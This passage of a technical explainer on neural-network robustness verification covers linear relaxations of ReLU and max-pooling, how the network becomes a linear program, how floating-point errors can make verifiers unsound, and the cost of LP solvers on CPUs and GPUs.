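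The equivalence also helps explain why an exact verifier in the previous section became far slower when a single number M, the larger of −l and u, replaced both bounds. The same elimination then gives h ≤ (z + M)/2, which is the upper side of the triangle for [−M, M]. For a neuron with bounds [−0.5, 2], M is 2, and the largest error at z = 0 rises from 0.4 to 1. The program with M is still exact when a is restricted to 0 or 1, but its relaxation is looser, and an exact solver relies on that relaxation to rule out cases without exploring them.

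### Other shapes for one neuron

Several verifiers use larger shapes than the triangle. Linear bound propagation, for example, uses only one lower line and one upper line per neuron.

The simplest shape is the interval box, 0 ≤ h ≤ u, which discards the link between z and h. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) shows how to improve it by tilting its top and bottom edges. Both edges have the same slope λ, with the bottom edge passing through (0, 0) and the top edge through (u, u). The vertical distance between them is u(1 − λ), so a steeper slope gives a smaller area. The slope cannot exceed u/(u − l), because the top edge would then pass below (l, 0) and cut off part of the ReLU's graph. At this maximum slope, the shape is a parallelogram whose top edge is the upper side of the triangle and whose bottom edge is h = uz/(u − l).

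Fast-Lin, the verifier of Weng and colleagues, and DeepZ both use this parallelogram. DeepZ describes sets of values by zonotopes, which are images of a cube under an affine map. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so a triangle cannot be a zonotope.

CROWN and DeepPoly, two later methods, keep the triangle's upper side but allow the slope of the lower line to differ from it. The lower line is h ≥ αz. Any α from 0 to 1 is sound, because αz never exceeds max(0, z) in that range, and the parallelogram is the case α = u/(u − l). The area between the two lines is

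(u − l)(−αl + (1 − α)u)/2.

The area changes linearly with α, so it is always smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. The minimum is at α = 1 if u is larger than −l, and at α = 0 if u is smaller. DeepPoly follows this rule, according to *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020). *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) reports that most methods choose their two lines to minimise the area between them.

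The table compares the shapes. The last column gives the range of y in the running network when neurons 1 and 2 both use the given shape and neurons 3 and 4 are exact.

| Shape | Lower side | Upper side | Area on [−2, 2] | Area on [−0.5, 2] | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | max(0, z) | sloping line | 2 | 0.5 | [0, 2] |
| One lower line, α = 0 | 0 | sloping line | 4 | 2.5 | [0, 3] |
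| One lower line, α = 1 | z | sloping line | 4 | 0.625 | [0, 3] |
| Parallelogram | uz/(u − l) | sloping line | 4 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| Interval box | 0 | u | 8 | 5 | [−3, 3] |

All of these shapes contain the triangle because they are convex and contain the graph. The shape with α = 0 also lies inside the box. In most other pairs, neither shape contains the other. On [−2, 2], for example, the parallelogram includes (−2, −1), which the box excludes, and the box includes (−2, 2), which the parallelogram excludes. The same is true of two shapes with different α, because the flatter lower line allows smaller outputs when z is positive and the steeper one allows smaller outputs when z is negative. The triangle is the intersection of the shapes with α = 0 and α = 1.

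The lower bound on y is 0 for every shape that keeps the sloping line, because minimising y pushes h1 and h2 up. The lower lines affect only the upper bound, which is 2 (the true maximum) for the parallelogram and 3 for both α = 0 and α = 1. All three shapes have area 4, so area alone does not determine how tight the output bound is. A verifier can instead choose α to suit the quantity it is bounding, and Le and colleagues (2026) still allow any α from 0 to 1.

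### Max-pooling

Many image classifiers also contain max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of their inputs. For inputs c₁, …, c_k with lower bounds l₁, …, l_k and output d, Ehlers uses the constraints

d ≥ cᵢ for every i, and d ≤ (c₁ + … + c_k) − (l₁ + … + l_k) + max(l₁, …, l_k).

The upper limit is valid because one input equals d and each of the others is at least its lower bound. Salman and colleagues state that these constraints are not optimal, although Ehlers calls them the tightest linear constraints possible. For example, if two inputs both range over [0, 1], the upper limit becomes d ≤ c₁ + c₂. At c₁ = c₂ = 1 it allows d = 2, although neither input can exceed 1. Adding d ≤ 1 removes that error and, in this example, gives the exact convex hull. Ehlers's claim holds if the verifier has only lower bounds on the inputs. Any valid linear upper limit must then rise at least as fast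 as each input, and it must be at least max(l₁, …, l_k) when every input is at its lower bound, so it can never fall below Ehlers's limit.

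## How is the whole network turned into one linear program, and what does its answer prove?

A linear equation now describes each stable neuron, and the triangle's linear inequalities describe each unstable one. The affine equations between layers join these descriptions into a single linear program (LP), with a variable for each input, each pre-activation z and each ReLU output h.

### The complete program

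To check an image of class c against a rival class j, the verifier minimises the margin

y = (row c − row j of W⁽ᴸ⁾) · h⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + (b_c − b_j)

subject to the following constraints:

- **Input:** max(0, x⁰ᵢ − ε) ≤ xᵢ ≤ min(1, x⁰ᵢ + ε) for every pixel i, if brightness runs from 0 to 1.
- **Affine maps:** z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ for every layer before the last, with h⁽⁰⁾ = x.
- **Active neurons:** h = z.
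- **Inactive neurons:** h = 0.
- **Unstable neurons:** h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Convolutional layers need no constraint of their own. As Ehlers points out, they consist of ordinary weighted sums that share some of their weights.

Every run of the network satisfies these constraints, so the LP minimum is never above the true minimum m*. The program always has a minimum, because the box is not empty and every variable has finite bounds.

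The rival class appears only in the objective, so the nine programs for a ten-class network share one set of constraints. A single program for all rivals would have to subtract the largest rival score from the score of c, and that maximum is not a linear function of the scores. Solving the nine programs separately does not weaken the result, since the smallest of their minima is a lower bound on the margin over the strongest rival.

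### The procedure

Li and colleagues use the name LP-FULL for the verifier that relies on linear programs both for the bounds of hidden neurons and for the final margin. With a check for counterexamples added at the end, it works as follows:

1. Compute l and u for the first layer by interval arithmetic, which is exact there.
2. Class each neuron in the layer as active, inactive or unstable, and write down its constraints.
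3. Minimise and maximise each pre-activation in the next layer, subject to all the constraints written so far. This gives l and u for that layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last hidden layer, then apply step 2 to that layer.
5. For each rival class, minimise the margin subject to the full set of constraints.
6. If every minimum is positive, report that the network is robust on this region.
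7. Otherwise, run the input part of each solution through the real network. If the network misclassifies one of these inputs, report it as a counterexample. If it classifies them all correctly, report "unknown".

Salman and colleagues describe each program in step 3 as the final program cut off at an earlier layer, with one row of that layer's weight matrix as the objective. Because the verifier goes through the layers in order, valid bounds for one layer make the next layer's bounds valid, and so on up to the margin.

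Ehlers's verifier Planet instead searches for a counterexample by checking whether any point satisfies the constraints and violates the property. For a single margin the two forms are equivalent, because the minimum of y is positive exactly when no point has y ≤ 0. The second form also covers violations that require several linear conditions on the inputs and outputs to hold at once. For other logical combinations, Ehlers suggests building the condition into the network as an extra output whose sign shows whether it holds.

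### Solving the running network

Neuron 3 is active and neuron 4 is inactive, so h3 = x1 + 2 and h4 = 0. After substituting for the pre-activations as well, the program has four variables. Minimise

y = x1 + 2 − h1 − h2

subject to

- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1,
- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2 and h1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2,
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2.

The upper limits on h1 and h2 add up to x1 + 2, as in the earlier bound on neuron 5, so y is at least 0. At any input in the square, h1 and h2 can both lie on the upper sides of their triangles, which makes y exactly 0. The LP minimum is therefore 0, compared with −3 from interval arithmetic and a true minimum of 1.

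The linear program rules out the combination that gives the interval bound, h3 = 1 with h1 = h2 = 2, because h1 + h2 is at most 1 when x1 = −1.

### What looser bounds cost

Suppose the verifier had only the bounds [−4, 4] for z1 and z2. These are valid, since both pre-activations stay within [−2, 2], but they raise the upper sides of the triangles to h1 ≤ (z1 + 4)/2 and h2 ≤ (z2 + 4)/2. The upper limit on h1 + h2 is now x1 + 4, and the LP minimum falls to −2. Bounds of [−M, M] on both neurons give a minimum of 2 − M for any M of at least 2, so widening each bound by one unit lowers the margin by one unit.

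The table shows which properties each method can prove.

| Property | True? | Intervals (y ≥ −3) | LP with [−4, 4] (y ≥ −2) | LP with [−2, 2] (y ≥ 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y > −2.5 | yes | not proved | proved | proved |
| y > −0.5 | yes | not proved | not proved | proved |
| y > 0.5 | yes | not proved | not proved | not proved |
| y > 1.5 | no | not proved | not proved | not proved |

The looser program still contains the input box, which alone implies that z1 lies between −2 and 2. This doesn't tighten the triangle, because the slope and height of its upper side are constants that the verifier computed beforehand from the bounds it had. To use the range implied by the box, the verifier has to minimise and maximise z1 first and then rebuild the triangle with the results.

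The looser bounds also affect later layers. The bounds [−2, 2] were enough to show that neuron 5, whose input is y, is active. With [−4, 4], the lower bound on z5 is −2 and the upper bound is still 2, so neuron 5 counts as unstable and gets a triangle with a maximum error of 1, although it never switches off.

### Reading a failure

A minimum of zero or below is inconclusive, but the solver also returns an input x and values for every z and h. The input is a valid one inside the box, but the network may not produce those values of h from it. The verifier can run x through the network to get the true values. If the true margin is zero or negative, x is a counterexample and the question is settled. If it is positive, the check shows only that this input is safe.

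The property y > 1.5 is false for the running example network. The LP minimum of 0 is too low to prove it, and every input in the square is part of some minimising solution, so the input returned depends on the solver. The simplex method, which moves between corners of the allowed set, would return a corner of the square such as (1, 1). The real output there is 1, so (1, 1) is a counterexample. A solver that approaches the minimum through the interior of the allowed set might solve the program correctly but return (0, 0), where the real output is 2, and so miss the violation.

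The property y > 0.5 is true, so no minimiser can produce a counterexample. The verifier must return "unknown", however accurately it solves the program.

Comparing the solver's values with the true ones also shows which neurons make the relaxation loose. At (1, 1), the solver correctly sets h1 = 2, but it sets h2 = 1 when the true value is 0, because z2 = 0. Neuron 2 therefore accounts for the whole gap between 0 and 1 at that input. If every h in a solution equals max(0, z), the solution matches what the network computes on that input, and the LP minimum is the true minimum.

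### Rounding errors

All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Floating-point numbers keep only a fixed number of binary digits, so most operations round their results, and the order of operations can change the answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which in double precision comes to 0 from left to right but to 1 if the subtraction is done first.

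LP solvers add errors of their own. They accept points that violate the constraints by less than a small tolerance, and *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima* warns that they sometimes miss the optimum without reporting a problem. A reported minimum of 0.0000001 therefore does not prove that the margin is positive. Errors in the hidden layers can also invalidate the proof. If the true minimum of a pre-activation is slightly below zero but the solver reports zero, the verifier writes h = z for a neuron that can switch off. The program then excludes some activations that the network can produce, and its minimum may be too high.

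Planet's only protection against this was to use double precision and to require a difference of at least 0.0001 before treating one node value as larger than another during the search. Ehlers considered this sufficient for his experiments because the networks he trained tended not to have extreme weights, and he saw no disagreement between Planet's results and those of Yices, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas with arithmetic. That is reassuring about those networks, but a fixed threshold has no proven relation to the size of the error, which depends on the weights and the depth.

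### A bound that survives an inaccurate solver

A verifier can obtain a rigorous bound without solving the program exactly. Neumaier and Shcherbina published the general method in 2004, and Steffy and Wolter, in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, give a clear derivation. Collect all the variables in a vector v and write the program as

minimise cᵀv subject to Av ≥ b and p ≤ v ≤ q,

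where p and q are finite limits on the variables, and each equation counts as two inequalities. Besides its minimiser, a solver usually returns an approximate dual solution, which contains a multiplier for each row of A. Call these multipliers λ and set any negative ones to zero. The rest takes three steps:

1. Compute the residual r = c − Aᵀλ, so that cᵀv = λᵀAv + rᵀv.
2. Since λ ≥ 0 and Av ≥ b, every allowed v satisfies cᵀv ≥ λᵀb + rᵀv.
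3. Each term rᵢvᵢ is at least the smaller of rᵢpᵢ and rᵢqᵢ.

The result is

cᵀv ≥ λᵀb + Σ min(rᵢpᵢ, rᵢqᵢ).

This holds for any non-negative λ, so poor multipliers from the solver loosen the bound but don't invalidate it. The verifier must still evaluate the formula with interval arithmetic or controlled rounding, so that rounding can only lower the result.

In the running network, the exact multipliers are 1 for each of the two upper limits and 0 for the other rows. Suppose the solver instead returns 0.99 for each of the two upper limits. In the form of the general program, these limits are (x1 + x2)/2 − h1 ≥ −1 and (x1 − x2)/2 − h2 ≥ −1. Including the constant 2 in the objective, the first part of the bound is 2 − 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.02, which is above the LP minimum of 0 and so is not a valid lower bound. The residual terms, 0.01·x1 − 0.01·h1 − 0.01·h2, add up to at least −0.05 because x1 ≥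 −1 and both h1 and h2 are at most 2. The corrected bound is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, which is valid and only slightly below the minimum.

The correction is small when the residual is small and the variables have narrow limits. Steffy and Wolter found that 31 of their 59 test problems had at least some variables without a limit, and the method can then fail to give a finite bound. A network's program avoids this problem because the verifier has already computed limits for every variable, but those limits can be wide. A residual of 10⁻⁹ on a variable that ranges up to 10⁶ can reduce the margin by up to 0.001, which is another reason to tighten the bounds in deep networks. According to Keil's *Verified Linear Programming*, the computation takes on the order of n² operations when all the limits are finite.

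Guilbeau and colleagues found sign errors in the originally published formulas for this safeguard after their own optimisation software produced contradictory results. On a small test problem with a true minimum of −18,000, the faulty formula gave a "lower bound" of about −3,023, while the corrected one gave about −18,963. Many papers had cited the original without reporting the error.

The safe bound is rigorous only for the linear program as the verifier wrote it down, so the program's coefficients must be safe too. The verifier has to round each l down and each u up, and make sure that rounding u/(u − l) never lowers the triangle's upper side below the ReLU.

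### Cases where rounding made a verifier wrong

The best-documented failures are in complete verifiers, which use mixed-integer programs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify on two networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They took 32 images for each, adjusted them so that the verifier only just certified them, and ran each network with five implementations of its convolutional layers. In 82 of the 320 cases (16 for MNIST and 66 for CIFAR-10), they found an input inside the certified region that the network classified differently when run. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, a fast convolution method called Winograd, accounted for 32 of the 82.

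Jia and Rinard chose these images to be borderline, so the 82 cases don't show how often certificates for ordinary images are wrong. The largest margin they overturned was 0.00032, which is small but about three times the threshold in Planet, though the two figures come from different networks and apply to different quantities.

Looser verifiers did better on the same images. CROWN, which uses linear bound propagation, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the borderline versions, because its bounds were too loose to certify a margin that close to zero. The triangle LP should have some of the same protection when its minimum is well below the true minimum, but not when nearly all the neurons are stable and the two minima almost coincide. Loose bounds don't protect against someone who can choose the network's weights. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN certified as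 robust, and found adversarial inputs for it under all five implementations.

Szász and colleagues report that Zombori and others (2021) exploited numerical errors in the mixed-integer solver used by a complete verifier, and that sound verifiers based on bound propagation do not have this weakness.

Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger region than the one claimed, for example ε = 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999, does not guarantee the claim, because the error may exceed the added margin. They consider three sounder options: solving with exact fractions, which they expect to be slow; rounding every step in the safe direction; and quantising the network so that its own rounding becomes predictable. In 2020 they knew of no complete floating-point verifier that gave a real guarantee. Researchers have worked on the problem since, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under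 Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a paper on sound floating-point verification with mixed-integer programming.

Even if the verifier uses exact arithmetic, a proof about the network as a mathematical function may not hold for the program that runs on a particular machine, because the order of additions can depend on the hardware and even change from run to run. Szász and colleagues prove that bounds on the exact output can fail to contain the computed output. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Such networks require a malicious designer. For ordinary networks, Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a sound verifier's results cover.

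## Why does the linear program become expensive for a large network?

After substitution, the linear program (LP) for the network in the running example has four variables and can be solved by hand. For a large network, the total solving time depends on how long each program takes and how many programs the verifier has to solve. An extra neuron makes every program for the later layers larger and slower to solve, and if the neuron's sign is uncertain, the verifier must also solve separate programs for it.

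### The size of one program

For a network with d inputs and N hidden neurons, the program has d + 2N variables: one per input and two per hidden neuron (z and h). Each hidden neuron adds one affine equation, and each unstable neuron adds two inequalities for the sloping sides of its triangle. Limits on a single variable, such as h ≥ 0 or the range of a pixel, add very little computation because solvers handle them separately.

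All these counts grow in proportion to the number of neurons, but the number of non-zero coefficients can grow faster. It also affects the running time more, because solvers store only the non-zero coefficients and process them repeatedly. In a dense layer, every neuron has a weight for every output of the previous layer, so doubling the width of every hidden layer doubles the number of hidden neurons but quadruples the number of weights between them. In a convolutional layer, each neuron has weights only for a small patch of the previous layer.

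Two of the MNIST networks that Salman and colleagues tested show the difference. The dense one has nine hidden layers of 500 neurons each. The convolutional one has two convolutional layers with 4 by 4 filters, followed by a layer of 100 neurons. The counts below are calculated from these architectures, assuming that every neuron is unstable.

| | Dense | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 4,500 | 4,804 |
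| Variables | 9,784 | 10,392 |
| Affine equations | 4,500 | 4,804 |
| Sloping sides of triangles | 9,000 | 9,608 |
| Non-zero coefficients | 2,414,500 | at most 632,404 |

The dense network has 784 × 500 + 8 × 500 × 500 = 2,392,000 weights up to its last hidden layer. Each equation adds one coefficient for its own z, and each triangle adds four. The figure for the convolutional network is an upper limit because neurons at the edge of the image have fewer inputs. The convolutional network has slightly more variables than the dense one but only about a quarter of the coefficients.

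A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in its input, but the linear program needs a separate copy of them for each position. The second layer of the convolutional network stores 8,192 weights, which become up to 401,408 coefficients in the program. A network's parameter count can therefore be far smaller than the number of coefficients in its linear program.

Stable neurons make the program smaller. An inactive neuron disappears, along with its equation, its two variables and all its outgoing weights. In the middle of the dense network, this removes about 1,000 coefficients per neuron. An active neuron needs no triangle and only one variable, because h = z. Tjeng and colleagues counted 121 unstable neurons out of 4,804 in a small convolutional network, so only 242 of its 9,608 sloping sides remain.

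A verifier can also eliminate an active neuron by substituting its formula into the next layer, but this sometimes makes the program larger. Suppose three consecutive dense layers have 500 neurons each, and 100 neurons in the middle layer are active. Eliminating those 100 removes about 100,000 incoming and outgoing weights, but it links the outer two layers directly, which can add up to 250,000 coefficients. If 400 are active, eliminating them removes about 400,000 weights and still adds at most 250,000 coefficients. With these layer sizes, substitution makes the program smaller once more than half of the middle layer is active.

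### The number of programs

Each hidden neuron after the first layer may need two linear programs, one for its lower bound l and one for its upper bound u. The first layer needs none, because interval arithmetic is exact there. With nine more programs for the rival classes, the dense network needs up to 8,009 programs per image and the convolutional one up to 3,345.

If 10,000 hidden neurons need two programs each and every program takes one minute, a single image would take 20,000 minutes, or about 333 CPU-hours. At that rate, the 10,000 test images of MNIST would take about 380 CPU-years. These figures are based on an assumed solving time, not measurements of a network.

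The bounds hold for only one input region, so they must be recomputed for each new image or ε. Salman and colleagues looked for the largest ε at which they could certify each image, so they had to repeat the whole calculation for every ε they tried. Because this took so much computation, they limited the experiment to ten images per dataset and stopped each search at a much coarser precision than they used for a faster method.

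Trying interval arithmetic first, as Tjeng and colleagues do, avoids solving many of these programs. Xiao and colleagues' network has the same layer sizes as the convolutional one in the table, and interval arithmetic left about 258 of its neurons unsettled in the layers after the first. These neurons need at most about 517 programs instead of 3,336.

The verifier can also take all the hidden bounds from a faster method and solve only the nine linear programs for the output margins, although the triangles are then larger. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) goes further and keeps the hidden neurons out of the linear programs altogether. It uses linear bound propagation to obtain a single linear bound on the output in terms of the input, then optimises that bound over the input region with a few small programs. The regions come from control problems and have slanted sides,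 so the best value cannot be read off directly as it can for a box. On the paper's benchmarks, the method ran 6.1 times faster on one CPU than α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier based on bound propagation, did on a graphics processor. Linear programs can thus be solved quickly when there are few of them and each has few variables.

### Each layer waits for the one before

Within a layer, all the programs have the same constraints and differ only in the objective, so separate processors can solve them at the same time. The layers must be solved in order, because the programs for the next layer include the current layer's triangles, which depend on the bounds l and u computed for the current layer.

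Suppose the 10,000 neurons in the illustration form ten layers of 1,000. With 2,000 processors, each layer would take one minute, and the whole image would take about eleven minutes, including the margins. Adding more processors would not reduce this time. Each layer also takes as long as its slowest program, so if one program per layer took ten minutes, the total would exceed 100 minutes and most of the processors would be idle for most of that time. A cluster can use idle processors to work on other images, since images are independent of one another, but this increases the number of images completed per day without making any single image faster.

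The programs also get larger with depth. In the dense network, a program for the second layer contains the 392,000 weights of the first layer, and a program for the ninth contains the 2,142,000 weights of the first eight. Salman and colleagues found that solving times rose from layer to layer.

### The simplex method

If a linear program has a minimum and its allowed set has corners, the minimum occurs at one or more of those corners. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves along the edges of the set from one corner to another without making the objective worse. Each move is called a pivot.

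The method can easily find a starting point by running a corner of the input box through the network. The resulting values of z and h form a corner of the allowed set, because every h lies on the lower side of its triangle. In the example network, the input (1, 1) gives h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and y = 1. A single pivot can then raise h2 to 1, where it meets the upper side of its triangle and y reaches its minimum of 0.

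This final corner also shows a common source of delay. It is degenerate, meaning that more constraints hold with equality there than are needed to fix the point. With four variables, four equalities are enough, but here there are five: x1 = 1, x2 = 1, the upper side for h2, and both sloping sides for h1, which meet because z1 has reached its upper bound of 2. The simplex method records its position as a list of just enough constraints to fix it, so this corner has several possible lists, and a pivot may swap one for another without moving or lowering the objective. A network's program can have a degenerate corner wherever the z of an unstable neuron reaches exactly l or u.

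At each pivot, the simplex method solves systems of linear equations whose size grows with the number of constraints. The number of pivots usually grows too, and in the worst case it is exponential in the size of the program. However, Lu and Yang (2025) point out in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* that the method performs well in practice.

The simplex method's main advantage for a verifier is the warm start, where it begins a new program from the solution of a similar one. The programs for two neurons in the same layer have the same constraints, so the best corner for one is an allowed starting corner for the other. When a constraint changes, as in branch and bound, a variant called the dual simplex method can usually continue from the old solution. Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026) note in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel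 LP Solving in MIP* that a program that differs only slightly from the previous one often needs very few pivots.

The saving from a warm start should be less reliable between two neurons of the same layer, because their weights can point in unrelated directions and the best corners may be far apart. Warm starts are also hard to combine with parallel computing. If 1,000 processors each begin a program at the same moment, none can start from another's result.

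### Interior-point methods

An interior-point method approaches the minimum through the inside of the allowed set instead of moving through a long sequence of corners. It usually needs only a few dozen steps, but each step takes a lot of computation because the solver has to solve a large system of linear equations. To do this, it factorises a matrix, writing it as a product of triangular matrices so that the equations can be solved one at a time. The matrix depends on the current point, so the solver must factorise it again at every step.

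Factorising can turn the zeros that made the original program compact into nonzero entries, an effect called fill-in. When the solver eliminates a variable, all the variables that shared an equation with it become linked to each other. Eliminating a variable linked to 16 others can create up to 120 new links. Lu and Yang measured fill-in on 383 standard test problems. The problems took up about 5 megabytes on average, and Cholesky factorisation, a common type, needed a further 481 megabytes.

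Fill-in tends to occur because neurons in the same layer draw on the same earlier outputs. In a rough worst case, the matrix has one row per hidden neuron and fills in completely. For 4,804 neurons, its triangular factor would take about 92 megabytes to store and 37 billion arithmetic operations to compute at each step. For 48,064 neurons, the size of the large convolutional network of Tjeng and colleagues, it would take about 9 gigabytes and 37 trillion operations. Ten times as many neurons would therefore require 100 times the memory and 1,000 times the arithmetic. Solvers choose the order of elimination to limit fill-in, so they normally need less memory and arithmetic than this, especially for convolutional layers.

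Interior-point methods also gain little from warm starts. The solution of the previous program lies on the boundary of the feasible set, so it is a poor starting point for methods that work by staying away from the boundary.

### First-order methods

A first-order method avoids factorisation and uses only multiplications by the program's matrix. The main one for large linear programs is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, or PDHG. With the program written, as before, as

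minimise cᵀv subject to Av ≥ b and p ≤ v ≤ q,

PDHG keeps a current guess v and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for every row of A. Each multiplier acts as a price on violating its constraint. One step makes two updates:

1. v′ = v − τ(c − Aᵀλ), with each entry then moved back between its limits p and q if it has left them.
2. λ′ = λ + σ(b − A(2v′ − v)), with every negative entry then set to zero.

Here τ and σ are step sizes. The first update lowers the objective, given the current dual variables. The second increases the dual variables of violated constraints and decreases those of constraints with slack.

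The term 2v′ − v extrapolates slightly in the direction v is moving, and without it the method can fail. Lu and Yang illustrate this with a problem that has one variable and one multiplier, whose solution is (3, 0). Starting from (2, 2) with step sizes of 0.2, a method without this term moves to (1.6, 1.8). Its distance from the solution grows from 2.24 to 2.28, and it continues to spiral outwards. PDHG moves to (1.6, 1.64), at a distance of 2.16, and spirals inwards.

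Each step takes little computation, but a precise answer may require many steps. Lu and Yang report that plain PDHG solved only 113 of the 383 test problems to a relative accuracy of 10⁻⁴ within 100,000 steps, and only 48 to 10⁻⁸. An improved version that rescales the problem, adapts the step sizes and restarts from time to time solved 371 to 10⁻⁴ and 334 to 10⁻⁸. Researchers are still working to reduce the number of steps, for example in *Reinforcement Learning to Accelerate Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient for Linear Programming* (2026).

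Verification may tolerate an inaccurate LP solution better than many other applications of linear programming. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid lower bound after the correction in the previous section, so stopping the solver early loosens the bound but leaves it sound. The looser bound matters when a margin is close to zero, or when a small change in l or u would determine whether a hidden neuron is stable.

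### Why graphics processors help some methods more than others

A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simple cores that work best when they all carry out the same operation on different data. Neural networks suit this hardware well, but the simplex method does not, because each pivot depends on the result of the one before.

Interior-point methods offer more parallel work, but the gain depends on the pattern of non-zero coefficients. In Lu and Yang's tests, a GPU multiplied a sparse matrix by a vector more than 100 times faster than a CPU in some large cases, but the speed-up for Cholesky factorisation was much smaller and did not grow consistently with problem size. Other parts of an interior-point solver remain sequential even when factorisation is fast. Memory is a further limit, since a GPU typically has much less than a high-end CPU system. In *Enforcing convex constraints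 in Graph Neural Networks*, Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2025) also describe factorisation as hard to run efficiently on GPUs, particularly for sparse matrices.

PDHG spends nearly all its time multiplying a matrix by vectors and needs little memory beyond what the problem itself takes up. It therefore suits a GPU much better than the other two methods, but it also needs more steps, which could cancel the gain in speed.

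### What the programs have cost in practice

When Ehlers tried his verifier Planet on LeNet, a well-known network for recognising digits, computing a lower bound for a single variable took more than 30 minutes. That bound required solving one linear program, and Planet solves at least two per node before its main search begins. At 30 minutes each, 100 nodes would take at least 100 hours. Ehlers had to replace LeNet with a much smaller network of 9,344 connections.

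He ran the experiments in 2017 on one thread of a laptop processor with GLPK, an open-source solver that he described as less optimised than commercial ones. The 30 minutes are therefore a poor guide to how long the same program would take today. But they show that the size of a single program could be an obstacle, regardless of how many programs had to be solved.

Salman and colleagues faced the second problem, the number of programs. They planned for 10 seconds per program and roughly one program per neuron for each image. At that rate, checking ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons would take a million seconds, or more than 11 days, and they had many networks to test. They solved about 100 million programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, each with two virtual processors and 7 gigabytes of memory. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years, or about 7 CPU-seconds per program.

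With so many short jobs, the time needed to assign each one to a machine also mattered. One extra second per job would have added more than three CPU-years, so Salman and colleagues needed a scheduling system with very low delay.

Salman and colleagues found that solving times rose as networks became wider or deeper. Networks trained for robustness also seemed to take longer than normally trained ones, although exact verifiers take less time on robustly trained networks. They suggest that this was because their linear programs did not take advantage of stable neurons, which robust training tends to produce many of.

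Results from Tjeng and colleagues support the idea that stability makes a large difference. They needed 7.66 seconds per image when they used linear programs for every neuron of a mostly stable network. That is a few milliseconds per program, compared with several seconds in the experiments of Salman and colleagues. Stability may explain only part of the difference, because the two groups used different software and hardware, and many of the networks Salman and colleagues tested were bigger.

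### General-purpose solvers on graphics processors

Solvers have changed considerably since those experiments. In 2021, researchers released PDLP, a solver based on an improved version of PDHG, and Google added an implementation to its OR-Tools software in 2022. A GPU version, cuPDLP, followed in November 2023. NVIDIA included its own implementation in its cuOpt optimisation software in March 2024, and several commercial solvers adopted the method at about the same time.

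Lu and Yang compared cuPDLP and a newer variant, r²HPDHG, with the commercial solver Gurobi on relaxations of mixed-integer programs from many fields. The table gives average solve times in seconds at a relative accuracy of 10⁻⁴, grouped by the number of non-zero coefficients. The averages are shifted geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very slow problems.

| Solver | 100,000 to 1 million | 1 to 10 million | Over 10 million |
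|---|---|---|---|
| cuPDLP (GPU) | 8.61 | 14.80 | 111.19 |
| r²HPDHG (GPU) | 6.61 | 7.84 | 90.81 |
| Gurobi, primal simplex | 12.56 | 188.81 | 3,145.49 |
| Gurobi, dual simplex | 8.75 | 66.67 | 591.63 |
| Gurobi, interior-point | 5.30 | 45.01 | 415.78 |

By size, the convolutional network's program belongs in the first column, where Gurobi's interior-point method was fastest. The dense network's program belongs in the second, where the GPU solvers were about three and six times as fast as Gurobi's best method. This comparison is only suggestive, because a network's program is structured differently from most of the test problems.

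The comparison also favours the GPU solvers in some respects. They ran on an NVIDIA H100, which is far more expensive than the 16-thread CPU used for Gurobi, and the times in the table exclude presolve, which simplifies a problem before solving starts. With presolve, cuPDLP and Gurobi's interior-point method took similar times. At an accuracy of 10⁻⁸, the interior-point method remained ahead. High accuracy is still a weakness of newer GPU solvers such as *H-PDLP* (2026), which trails its competitors mainly at the stricter accuracy setting.

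Even with a faster solver, the verifier still has to solve thousands of large programs. Blin and colleagues address this with a version of PDHG that solves many programs at once if they share the matrix A. It stores each program's variables as a column of one matrix, so that one multiplication advances every program by a step. In a test on one problem, these multiplications took about 0.03 milliseconds whether the batch contained 32 programs or 512.

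Blin and colleagues intend batched solving partly for bound tightening, and the programs of a single layer fit this use exactly. The dense network would need eight batches of up to 1,000 programs, one for each hidden layer after the first, plus a small batch for the margins. The layers would still have to be processed in order. Blin and colleagues also warn that some earlier work exaggerated the benefit of GPUs by comparing them with a simplex method that started every program from scratch. With warm starts, the simplex method can still be better for smaller problems.

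It is an open question whether these solvers would make the triangle program practical to solve for large networks. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no published timings for PDLP, cuPDLP or cuOpt on network verification. The nearest example is *B³-PWL* (2026), which uses a later version of cuPDLP within branch and bound for optimisation problems with piecewise-linear functions, a class that includes the ReLU.

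Most work on GPU verification has instead avoided general LP solvers. In *GEAR*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) credit linear bound propagation with speed-ups of several orders of magnitude over verifiers that use linear programming and related solvers. Bound propagation processes a network layer by layer, using the same kind of matrix operations that run the network.

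## Can the same bound be found without a linear programming solver?

Any non-negative multipliers give a valid lower bound on the triangle LP's minimum, so a verifier does not need an LP solver if it can choose good multipliers another way. One way is to make a single pass from the output back to the input, which takes about as much computation as the pass that calculates gradients during training.

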